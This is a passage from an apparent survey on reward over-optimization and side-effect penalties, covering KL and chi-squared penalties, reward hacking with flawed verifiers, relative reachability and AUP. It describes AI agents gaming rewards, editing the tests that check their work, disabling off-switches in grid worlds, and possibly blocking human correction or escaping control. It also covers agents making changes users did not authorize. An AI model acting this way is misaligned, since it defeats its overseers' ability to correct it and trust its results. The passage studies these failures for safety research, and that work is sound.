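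The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With noise-free labels, a curve proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$ plus a constant explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the best true score. A curve based on $\log M$ did almost as well, so the evidence for quickly diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The experiments selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model instead of training a new one. The same judge provided the labels and measured true quality, so the result applies to having too few labels and doesn't cover labels that reward the wrong thing.

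*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) presents a deliberately difficult problem in which the loss from best-of-N is at least proportional to $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, up to a ceiling, where $N$ is the number of answers drawn and $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's average squared error. Drawing more answers makes it more likely that the reward model overrates a bad one. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the bound reaches its ceiling at 100 answers.

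### When extreme errors cost almost nothing

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true quality fell only after a model had moved some distance from the starting model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a model can also exploit its reward while staying as close to the starting model as we like. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and look at how often the error is extreme in the starting model's answers. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential.

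Suppose the chance that the error exceeds $t$ is $1/t^3$. An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion answers. Now take a policy that copies the starting model but gives such answers 1% of the time. Its average proxy reward is higher by about 10 or more, and the KL divergence is only

$$0.01\log\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} + 0.99\log 0.99 \;\approx\; 0.15.$$

A policy that gives answers with reward errors above a million once in 100,000 times gains at least as much, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. With rarer answers that have even larger errors, a policy can achieve any proxy gain at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Such a policy almost always answers like the starting model, so its average true reward barely changes if the true reward has no such extremes.

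This doesn't work if the chance of an error above $t$ is $e^{-t}$. Giving errors above 1,000 a probability of 1% takes a divergence of about 10 nats, and giving errors above a million a probability of one in 100,000 takes about the same. Both raise the average error by about 10, so moving to larger, rarer errors no longer helps. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true reward grow without limit.

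They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on random text, and the larger one also on ordinary chatbot text. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. A chatbot that produced the best example from this search 1% of the time would have raised its average reward by about 0.02, far too little to justify the resulting KL divergence of 13 nats from the original model.

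So this particular failure seems unlikely with those reward models. Kwa and colleagues add that light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and that in practice errors probably aren't independent of true quality. They also note that the construction doesn't work if the reward is bounded. Even with heavy tails, training may not find these policies, since they are only one family of high-scoring policies.

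### Steeper penalties and pessimistic reward models

A chi-squared penalty also blocks the construction with $1/t^3$. The divergence is about 100,000 for the policy that exploits errors above 1,000 and 100 million for the one that exploits errors above a million, so the penalty grows as the policy exploits larger errors. This only works if the errors have finite variance under the starting model. Otherwise, even a chi-squared penalty can become negligible.

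Huang, Zhan and colleagues add a chi-squared penalty to DPO by changing one line, replacing $\log z$ with $z + \log z$, where $z = \pi/\pi_0$. If rewards range from 0 to $R$, a KL penalty lets training multiply an answer's probability by as much as $e^{R/\beta}$. The new penalty limits the factor to roughly $1 + R/\beta$.

Suppose the starting model gives a certain answer one time in a million, that answer's reward is 20 higher than any other answer's, and β is 1. With a KL penalty, the trained model gives this answer 99.8% of the time, because $e^{20}$ is about 485 million. With the combined penalty, it gives the answer about 18 times in a million. In the citation example, the combined penalty would result in the share of invented citations rising from 10% to 20%, instead of to 45%.

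With suitable tuning, Huang and colleagues prove that the loss relative to any policy $\pi'$ shrinks in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\frac{\pi'(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons. $C$ is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of $\pi'$ from the starting model, as defined earlier. The chatbot can therefore compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover others badly. DPO doesn't have this property in general. But the best value of β depends on quantities that nobody knows in advance, and the proof assumes that people's choices follow the true reward. In Laidlaw and colleagues' chatbot test, where the proxy really was a different model from the true reward, a chi-squared penalty kept quality slightly above the starting model's.

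The penalty limits rare good answers as much as rare bad ones. If the one-in-a-million answer is a correct proof, the trained model will still give it only about 18 times in a million.

Developers can also make the reward pessimistic. They train several reward models and score each answer by the lowest of their ratings, or subtract a multiple of the models' disagreement. Under the first method, if four models give an invented citation 3 and a fifth gives it −1, it scores −1. Aouad and colleagues count ensembles and pessimistic adjustments among the methods that reduce over-optimization. But ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the title of one study they cite. One likely reason is that models trained on the same comparisons can share a mistake. If raters can't recognize invented citations, all five models may reward them.

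### Close to an imitator

The starting model, which we have so far treated as a trusted baseline, is a prediction of what people would write, and it can assign some probability to things people would never do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that closeness to such an imitator is weak evidence of closeness to the people it imitates.

Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, and the imitator takes it once in a thousand times. The imitation is excellent, with a KL divergence of only 0.001 nats from the person to the imitator. For an agent that always takes the action, the divergence from the agent to the imitator is 6.9 nats, but the divergence from the agent to the person is infinite. Imitation training heavily penalizes a model for ruling out something that people do, but barely penalizes it for giving a small probability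 to something they don't do.

Cohen and colleagues show why more training data need not remove this leftover probability in new situations. They study an ideal imitator that considers every program that could predict human behaviour, gives each an initial weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, and adjusts the weights as data come in. For any program that predicts people well, there is another that is identical except for an added instruction to do whatever maximizes the agent's reward once a certain event has happened. Until the event happens, both programs make the same predictions, so the data can't change their weights relative to each other.

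If the extra instruction takes 20 bits, the altered programs keep at least about a millionth of the originals' weight. An agent that waits for the event and then maximizes its reward therefore has a KL divergence of at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, from the imitator. This bound covers the agent's whole lifetime, because once the agent has started behaving that way, the imitator predicts that it will continue. Events that are both simple and new run out extraordinarily slowly as data accumulate, so a larger data set justifies hardly any increase in the KL budget.

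In an experiment, an agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the language model Mixtral wrote the student's lines. The agent's reward was how positive a small classifier rated the student's replies. Mixtral was also the starting model, and the agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation of 256 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted more of them. With 10 nats, the agent kept the conversation silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's conversations to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

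A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always produce behaviour that would otherwise occur in one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would respond to "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. The experiment supports the claim that a small budget lets an agent redirect an imitator to simple behaviour that people wouldn't show. It doesn't test whether strategies for escaping human control are also simple enough for this to work, and the theorem is about an imitator that nobody could build.

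Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the person gives it. If one plausible model gives two actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives them 50% each, the imitator gives them 50% and 30% and asks a person for help the remaining 20% of the time. If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. An agent close to this imitator is then at least as close to the person, and can't do anything the person never does.

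The pessimistic imitator asks for help less and less often in the long run, but nobody knows how to compute it for a large language model, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. A chi-squared penalty can be used now. It would penalize the switch to reward maximization far more heavily, with a divergence of up to about a million for 20 bits. Unlike the pessimistic imitator, it would still allow the switch if the reward were high enough.

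### Reasoning models without the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty towards a predictive model. Some open recipes for reasoning models have since dropped the penalty. Reasoning models learn to write long chains of thought before answering, often by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the average. Its original objective includes a KL penalty.

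*DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removes the KL penalty on the grounds that a reasoning model's outputs have to move far from the starting model's. It also replaces the learned reward model, which is prone to reward hacking, with a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise. A model trained with DAPO scored 50 points on a mathematics competition, and one trained with plain GRPO scored 30. The published breakdown of this gain has no entry for removing the penalty, so we can't tell how much that contributed.

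*UloRL* (2025) follows DAPO in dropping the penalty. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out that the penalty originally kept models in the region where a learned reward model is reliable, and argues that it may be unnecessary when there is no such reward model. Removing the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run a copy of the starting model.

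Other recipes keep the penalty. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which trains a model for materials science, uses it to prevent degraded language, drifting formats and "exploitative outputs". In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without a KL term when rewards were sparse. But that term measured distance from a recent version of the policy, so the result is evidence about training stability, not about protection from a wrong reward.

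DAPO and similar methods still limit how much each update can change the policy. With DAPO's settings, if a token starts a round with a probability of 1%, the objective gives no incentive to raise its probability above 1.28% in that round. But each round's limit is relative to the policy at the start of that round, so eighteen such rounds could take the token to 85%. Without the KL penalty, nothing in the objective keeps the model close to where it started.

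These recipes may not reflect what the largest laboratories do. DAPO's developers complained that the reports on OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 left out key training details, making the results hard to reproduce.

Checkers are proxies too, and the case for dropping the penalty is weaker when they are wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared training on flawed checkers with training on exact rewards. One overly lenient checker led to a loss in true reward in every replication, and the loss was statistically significant in most. A second lenient checker led to even more hacking.

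The damage a flawed checker does depends partly on the starting model. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained small policies on a checker that accepted two thirds of the initial answers. When hacks made up half of the hackable mix at the start, acceptance rose while correctness fell throughout. When they made up 30%, correctness fell only later, and when they made up 10%, both rose throughout the experiment.

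A KL penalty would reduce hacking in such cases, but it can't separate hacks from real solutions. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes that at the optimum, answers with equal reward keep the relative odds they had under the starting model. Suppose the starting model solves 20% of problems, fools the checker on 5% and fails the rest, and the checker gives 1 for accepted answers and 0 for others. With β = 1, the best policy solves 38% and fools the checker on 9.5%. With a negligible penalty, it solves 80% and fools the checker on 20%, so β = 1 cuts both by about half.

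*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a simple model of training with noisy checkers. In that model, a KL term pulls the total share of bad answers towards the starting model's share. This helps if the starting model rarely gives bad answers, but it holds training back if most of its answers are wrong.

Real training can depart from these optima because a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. *Wrong the Same Way* found more hacking when a hack was more universal, and the effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. There is little direct evidence on how much the KL penalty changes hacking in reasoning models. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes a different remedy, in which a learned reward model or another language model also checks whether the answer does what the user intended.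 This targets the mistake in the reward, but it requires a second model during training, and that model is also a proxy for what the user intended.

### Many small steps with tools

The KL penalty in GRPO applies to individual tokens, but some tokens matter far more than others. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses training in which a model is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The way to raise this reward with the smallest penalty is to leave the reasoning alone and change only the final answer. A model could write 2,000 tokens of ordinary reasoning and then always answer 7. It would get full reward and be penalised on only a few tokens.

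Harmless changes can add much more distance. If a model rewords 10,000 tokens of reasoning and each token adds an average of 0.01 nats, the total is 100 nats, even if every answer stays the same. So DAPO's objection to the penalty is reasonable, but it mostly concerns differences in wording.

The problem grows when a model acts through tools. Suppose a coding agent makes 200 tool calls in a run. At each call, the starting model has a 0.1% chance of editing the tests that check its work, and training raises this to 1%. The KL divergence is only 0.014 nats per call, or 0.0003 nats per token if a call takes 50 tokens. But the share of runs in which the agent edits the tests at least once rises from 18% to 87%.

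A penalty on the average per token hides this kind of change, because it stays the same however long the run is. *CatalyticMLLM* averages its penalty over the length of the answer. Cohen and colleagues recommend watching the total instead. When they lengthened the teacher's conversations without raising the total budget, the average per token fell. Even so, the teacher was silent about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more often with 20.

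The total in the coding example is 2.8 nats, which limits how far the outcomes can shift, because the KL divergence between two agents' outcomes can't be larger than the divergence between their complete runs. But an outcome that the starting model causes in one run in a million could still occur in about 24% of runs. The limit doesn't depend on how harmful the outcome is, so it is the same for an odd file name as for a deleted database.

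Closeness in text matches closeness in outcomes for a chatbot that only writes a reply, but not for an agent with tools, because many different texts can lead to the same outcome and one short command can change everything that follows. Developers could penalize distance between outcomes directly, for example by comparing which files the starting and trained models change and which messages they send. A chi-squared penalty on those outcomes would give the shift from one in a million to 24% a very large penalty, with a divergence of about 58,000. But the developers would have to decide which outcomes to compare, and they would need about a million runs of the starting model to see the rare one even once.

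## How does this differ from penalizing side effects?

Developers could also judge a coding agent's file changes without running the starting model. They could compare the files with what they would have been if the agent had done nothing, and penalize the agent for the difference. Such a side-effect penalty lowers an agent's reward when it changes its surroundings. Like the training-time baseline, it should protect against a reward function that leaves something out. But its baseline comes from the present world rather than from what the designer saw in training.

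Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give two examples. One agent has to cross a room quickly, and the shortest path leads through a vase. Another has to make an omelette. If they only maximize their reward, both agents will break something for good. The designer wants the agent in the room to walk around the vase, but nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs. A strict ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette, so the researchers subtract a penalty from the reward instead:

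$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state the agent's action leads to, $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures the deviation between them, and β is now the weight of the penalty. With a suitable weight, the agent walks around the vase because the penalty for breaking it outweighs the few steps saved, but it still breaks eggs to make an omelette because the reward outweighs the penalty.

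### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state. This causes problems when the world changes by itself. In a grid world called Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person. The agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. An agent without a penalty scored 0.8 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is the unwanted behaviour. With the starting-state baseline and either of the two main measures described below, the agent scored 0. It took the sushi off the belt to avoid a penalty for the dish being eaten, which can't be undone. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

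The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to stop them, and it scored close to 1. Another test, Vase, exposed a different problem, called offsetting. A vase will break when it reaches the end of a belt, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. Since the vase breaks if the agent does nothing, a rescued vase counts as a deviation at every later step. With five of the eight versions of the penalty tested, the agent took the vase off, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. An agent without a penalty scored 0.98 on the same test.

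*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is then penalized for the rescue only once, when it collects the reward, and gains nothing by undoing it. All eight versions passed the Vase test with this baseline. However, an agent that puts a vase on the belt doesn't break it immediately, and by the time the vase breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. To count such delayed effects, both groups simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, once after the action and once without it.

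Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline implies a different assumption about how the world comes to suit people. The assumption behind the starting state is that people have already arranged things as they want them. For inaction, it is that processes already under way will arrange things that way, and for stepwise inaction, it is that people and other processes keep adjusting to what the agent does.

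### Two measures of deviation

One way to measure deviation is to check whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. This measure reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so the agent is penalized no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. The measure failed in a test where the agent had to push a box out of its way. Pushing the box to the right leaves it movable, while pushing it down wedges it in a corner. The agent can't exactly undo either push, so both incurred the full penalty, and it took the shorter route that wedged the box.

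Relative reachability counts how much the agent has closed off. Let $R(x;y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$, which is $\gamma_r^N$ if the agent needs $N$ steps to get there (on average, if chance is involved). If $\gamma_r$ is 1, this is simply the chance of ever reaching $y$. The measure is the average loss of reachability over all states in the set $S$:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\left(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\right).$$

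Suppose a world has 100 states and the agent could reach all of them if it did nothing. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the penalty is 0.2 if the agent can still reach 80 states after pushing the box to the right, and 0.7 if it can reach only 30 after wedging the box. In the experiment, relative reachability raised the agent's score from 0 to nearly 1 with all three baselines.

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces the individual states with a set of other reward functions. The agent learns how much of each auxiliary reward it could collect and pays for changing those amounts:

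$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the highest total of auxiliary reward $i$ the agent can get after taking action $a$, and ∅ means doing nothing. If an agent could get 40 and 60 under two auxiliary rewards after doing nothing, and 30 and 60 after wedging a crate, the penalty is λ times 10/100.

AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, because a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage an agent facing shutdown from gaining ability by disabling its off-switch.

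Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five grid worlds, where the agent should avoid wedging a crate, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. The full version, with the stepwise baseline, passed all five tests. The agent stopped the pallet and disabled the switch when the baseline was the starting state, and it put the vase back when the baseline was inaction. The auxiliary rewards were random numbers with no information about crates or people, and as few as five were enough.

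The worlds were tiny, though, and the successful agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of them. A version that learned without a model disabled the off-switch.

### The weight

Turner and colleagues suggest that λ loosely expresses how wrong the designer thinks the reward may be, but they don't compute it from that doubt in their experiments. In most of their grid worlds, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every auxiliary value then falls to zero, so the penalty is λ and the agent nets 1 − λ. The agent still gains 0.33 at their default λ of 0.67, but it never goes to the goal if λ is above 1.

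Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best by the designer's true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. The failures are quite convincing because none of the eight weights prevented them. But the successes probably overstate how well the method would work in practice, since a real designer couldn't tune the weight this way.

Turner and colleagues think a designer can start with a high penalty weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, reply that the useful range may be so narrow that the designer could jump from a weight at which the agent does nothing to one at which it does damage. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight of an AUP-style penalty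 during use. They raise it after bad outcomes and lower it after good ones, to keep the long-run rate of bad outcomes at or below a chosen target.

### The training-time baseline beside them

| | Training-time baseline | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent compares | A plan's feature totals with those from training | The states it can still reach with those it could reach from the baseline state | What it could earn under other rewards after acting and after doing nothing |
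| Where the baseline comes from | Outcomes the designer saw or planned for | The present world at the start, or as it would be without the agent's actions | The present world after doing nothing for a step |
| Does finishing the task count as a departure? | No, if the robot also finished it in training | Yes, if it closes off other states | Yes, if it changes what the agent could earn |
| Does doubt about the reward set the weight? | Yes, uncertain features cost more | No, the designer picks it | Only in the designer's head |
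| Information needed | Features, the proxy reward, the training map and a posterior | A model of how states lead to one another | Auxiliary rewards, learned values for them and a way to do nothing |

The two kinds of baseline also mean different things. According to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), a side-effect baseline represents what happens by default, which needn't be safe or useful. It is used to separate out events the agent didn't cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly describes it as a reference for measuring impact, not a value for judging performance. In inverse reward design, the training-time baseline serves as both, since its reward is also the zero point for judging a plan.

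### Three cases where they disagree

The cases below are illustrations with invented numbers. In each one, a garden robot gets a reward of 20 for a delivery and loses 1 for each step.

On the training map, a tree blocks the only path, and the robot fells it on every trip. The designer watches this and keeps the reward function. Since every training route requires felling exactly one tree, the robot can't learn from training how large the penalty for felling a tree should be, and it could be anything from 1 to 15. On a new map, another tree blocks the path, but the robot can go around it in four extra steps. Felling the tree repeats the training outcome, so it scores 0 under every candidate reward. The detour loses 4 for the extra steps and gains between 1 and 15 for sparing the tree, so its worst case is −3, and the robot fells the tree.

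Now suppose the robot uses relative reachability with a stepwise baseline, and felling a tree makes half of all states unreachable. The robot receives a penalty of β/2 for felling the tree, so it takes the detour if β is above 8. Whether that is the better choice depends on why the designer accepted the felled tree. She may have wanted the path cleared, or she may have tolerated losing the tree because there was no other way through.

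Krakovna and colleagues object that inverse reward design assumes the given reward is correct for the training environment, so it can't prevent side effects that the reward already causes there. The model does allow for random mistakes by the designer, but not for damage she consistently overlooks.

In another case, the robot meets three cells of blue gravel that it never saw in training, and it can again take a four-step detour. Each gravel cell might be worth −5, 0 or +5. The worst case is −15 for the direct route and −4 for the detour, so the robot with the training-time baseline goes around. A robot that uses relative reachability without discounting drives straight across, because crossing gravel changes nothing and the robot can still reach every state it could reach before.

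The training-time baseline seems overcautious about gravel, but it would be the better choice for lava. A side-effect penalty discourages driving into lava only if the robot can predict that something will break. If the robot models lava as ordinary floor, it expects to reach the same states as before and receives no penalty. With the training-time baseline, it only has to detect that the ground is different from the ground in training.

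In the last case, the world has changed since training. The robot used to reach the target in six steps over dirt, but someone has since paved the path. A paved cell might be worth −5, 0 or +5. The robot can break up a cell's paving before driving over it, which takes one extra step per cell and leaves bare dirt. The table shows each plan's worst-case score relative to the training totals.

| Plan | Steps | Paved cells crossed | Worst case |
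|---|---|---|---|
| Drive over the paving | 6 | 6 | −30 |
| Break up the paving, then drive | 12 | 0 | −6 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | −14 |

The robot destroys the path because this is the easiest way to return its measurements to what they were in training. With an inaction baseline, it would have no reason to do this. The paving would still be there if the robot did nothing, so the robot would be penalized for breaking it up but not for driving over it.

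The robot can make this mistake because its features record the ground it crosses but not the damage it does to the ground. Suppose the designer adds a feature for broken paving, with the same range of possible weights. Breaking up six cells then has a worst case of −36, and the robot stays where it is.

### Interference, offsetting and remaking the training world

Breaking up the paving resembles interference. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) penalized an agent for any difference between the current features and those of the starting state. The features included the location of a toy train on a track, and the agent immediately broke the train, which kept its location the same. Like the garden robot, it damaged something valuable to keep a set of measurements steady.

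But the two baselines come from different times. With a starting-state baseline, the robot tries to prevent changes that happen after it arrives. It would leave the paving alone, because the path was already paved. With training totals as the baseline, it may try to reverse changes that people made, possibly on purpose, before it arrived.

Offsetting in its usual form is less of a problem for the training-time baseline, because the baseline includes the finished task. If the training runs ended with a rescued vase, putting the vase back on the belt would depart from them. However, the robot may do needless work to match the training totals. Suppose a new route takes four steps over dirt instead of the six in training, and a dirt cell might be worth anything from −1 to +2. The shorter route gains 2 by taking fewer steps but could lose 4 by crossing less dirt, so its worst case is −2. If the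 robot adds two pointless steps on dirt, it matches the training totals and scores 0.

### When doing nothing is a poor baseline

Doing nothing isn't always safe. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where inaction probably leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues add that if the penalty compares outcomes with inaction, the agent wouldn't be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash caused by doing nothing would have spilled it anyway. Training-time outcomes are a more sensible standard here, because the designer will have watched the car being driven.

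The stepwise baseline also removes some offsetting that people want. In one of Lindner and colleagues' examples, an agent leaves the house to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty. If the agent closed the door in training and the vase survived, staying close to the training totals would give it a reason to close the door again.

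The size of a change is also a poor guide to how bad it is. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste. One reaction produces a little toxic waste, and another produces a larger amount of harmless waste. The controller picks the toxic reaction, and changing the penalty's weight doesn't help because it changes the penalty per kilogram equally for both reactions. A training-time baseline would help if the plant ran the harmless reaction in training and the features measured each kind of waste separately. Features that measured only total mass wouldn't distinguish toxic waste from harmless waste.

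Inaction baselines also work badly in chaotic environments. If any movement changes the details of the weather a month later, every action looks like an enormous deviation, and the agent does nothing unless the penalty's weight is very small. Lindner and colleagues propose comparing the probabilities of outcomes rather than single sequences of events, but they knew of no method that did so. Feature expectations and occupancy measures already average over chance, so a change in which days have storms doesn't affect them if storms are equally common overall.

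Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a safe policy to use as the baseline instead of doing nothing, though this may take a lot of time or be impossible. This policy would be much like Laidlaw and colleagues' base policy. If the agent simulates it in the present world, the baseline changes along with the world. A base policy that drives along the path would drive over the paving, so the garden robot would have no reason to break it up. The drawback is that the designer may never have seen the outcome now used as the standard, let alone accepted it.

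### A side-effect penalty from doubt about the reward

The two approaches have a common root. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, consider an agent that starts with a probability distribution over rewards. At each step there is a chance $p$ that the designer tells it the true reward, and from then on it does whatever is best under that reward. Until then, they prove, it should maximize

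$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_R[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}_R[V^*_R(s)]$$

with a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. $V^*_R(s)$ is the most the agent could earn from state $s$ onwards if $R$ were the true reward. So the agent weighs the average reward of a state against how well placed it would be if the correction came now.

We can turn this into a side-effect penalty by dividing by $1-p$ and subtracting the average value of the state $s_i^\varnothing$ that the agent would have reached at step $i$ by doing nothing:

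$$\mathbb{E}_R[R(s_i)] \;-\; \frac{p}{1-p}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s_i^\varnothing) - V^*_R(s_i)\right].$$

Suppose half of the candidate rewards give 1 for every step with an intact vase, and the other half give 1 for every step with a broken one. The average reward is 0.5 whether or not the vase is broken, so the agent's caution comes from future value. With γ = 0.99, an agent that learns the true reward while the vase is intact can earn 100 if the designer wants it intact, or 99 if the designer wants it broken, since the agent can still break it. If the vase is already broken, the agent can earn 0 in the first case and 100 in the second. Breaking the vase therefore lowers the average future value from 99.5 to 50. If $p$ is 1%, the agent loses about 0.5 per step, as much as the average reward.

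Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli's agent maximizes expected reward, like the averaging robot that drove over the lava, but it has a reason to keep its options open because it expects to learn the true reward. If $p$ is zero, the penalty disappears. The training-time baseline also protects a robot that nobody will correct.

The weight $p/(1-p)$ in this formula has a different meaning from the weight in the earlier paper on AUP. It depends on how soon the correction is likely to come, not on how wrong the reward may be. Doubt about the reward affects the size of the loss through the average over candidates.

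The formula doesn't justify the inaction baseline. The value of the inaction state is the same whatever the agent does, so subtracting it can't change the best policy for a planner that averages. The absolute value in AUP and the cut-off at zero in relative reachability don't follow from the formula either. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli say they haven't derived any existing method, and that the choice of baseline is still "more of an art than a science".

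They tested AUP in two of the earlier grid worlds by revealing the true reward after ten steps. Over 1,000 random true rewards, AUP beat an ordinary agent 78% of the time in the world with the crate but only 49% of the time in the world with the person. They can't explain the difference, because AUP's auxiliary rewards came from the same random distribution as the true rewards and it should have done well in both worlds. When the true reward penalized the side effect, AUP was ahead by 472 and 495 points in the two worlds. When they reversed that reward, AUP was behind by only 2 and 20 points, because it could still cause the side effect after the reward was revealed.

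The theory assumes that the correction arrives no matter what the agent does. The researchers warn that a real agent might preserve its own abilities by preventing people from correcting it or by moving out of their reach.

### Reading preferences from the present world

Shah and colleagues infer a reward from the state of the world when the robot starts acting. People have usually been living there already, so the state contains evidence of what they want. For example, if a vase is still intact in the middle of a room that someone has been walking through, that person probably cared about it, because someone who didn't would likely have knocked it over.

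Their method adapts maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which normally requires whole demonstrations. The robot sees only the last state $s_0$, so it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led there:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history} \mid \theta).$$

It picks the weights θ that make the observed state most likely and adds the resulting reward to the one the designer wrote. This is close to inverse reward design, but it uses the present state of the world as evidence instead of the training outcome.

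The robot passed five of six tests. It avoided the vase in its way and left the toy train running, because the train's changing location didn't help explain the state the robot saw. The method didn't cause interference in this world, although Krakovna and colleagues had expected it to because it relies on the starting state. The robot also picked apples without any instruction after seeing apples in a basket, and it put a battery in a train when the designer's reward didn't include the train. The agent with the relative reachability penalty let the train stop, because that penalty treats using up a battery as a side effect.

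In the test the robot failed, the vase stood far from any route the person would have taken, so its survival was no evidence of what she wanted. The robot gave it a weight near zero and drove through it. In inverse reward design, the weight on lava also stays uncertain for lack of evidence, but this robot planned with a single best estimate. If it had kept a posterior over the weights and planned for the worst case, it would have had a reason to go around the vase, as the agents with side-effect penalties did.

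In the garden example, this kind of evidence would count against breaking up the paving, because someone presumably laid it on purpose. But the method requires a known model of how the world works and a hand-written set of features to look at. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced both with learned models, and their agent reproduced a specific skill in simulated robots from a single state.

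### What counts as a side effect in an office

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured side effects in language-model agents but did not test a penalty. Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorized, and a program counted any other change as a violation. Violations occurred in 15.2% of runs overall, ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

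Among runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% contained a violation. This figure includes ambiguous requests, where the right response was to ask a question and make no changes. On the other 156 tasks, the rate was 4.1%.

The standard here is whether the user permitted the action, and neither kind of baseline captures that well. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan, but there are two with the same subject. Forwarding either is equally irreversible, so relative reachability would penalize both about the same. The training totals wouldn't distinguish them either if the agent usually forwarded one email per request in training. In another task, the agent answers a customer and also comments on a linked internal ticket. The comment changes very little and may well have been routine in training, but the user didn't ask for it.

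## What happens when deployment no longer resembles training?

The garden robot could avoid the blue gravel because the map had a familiar route around it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think the training feature counts worked well in Lavaland for the same reason. The training-time baseline protects much less well if there is no familiar route or the robot doesn't notice that it has left familiar ground.

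### No familiar outcome within reach

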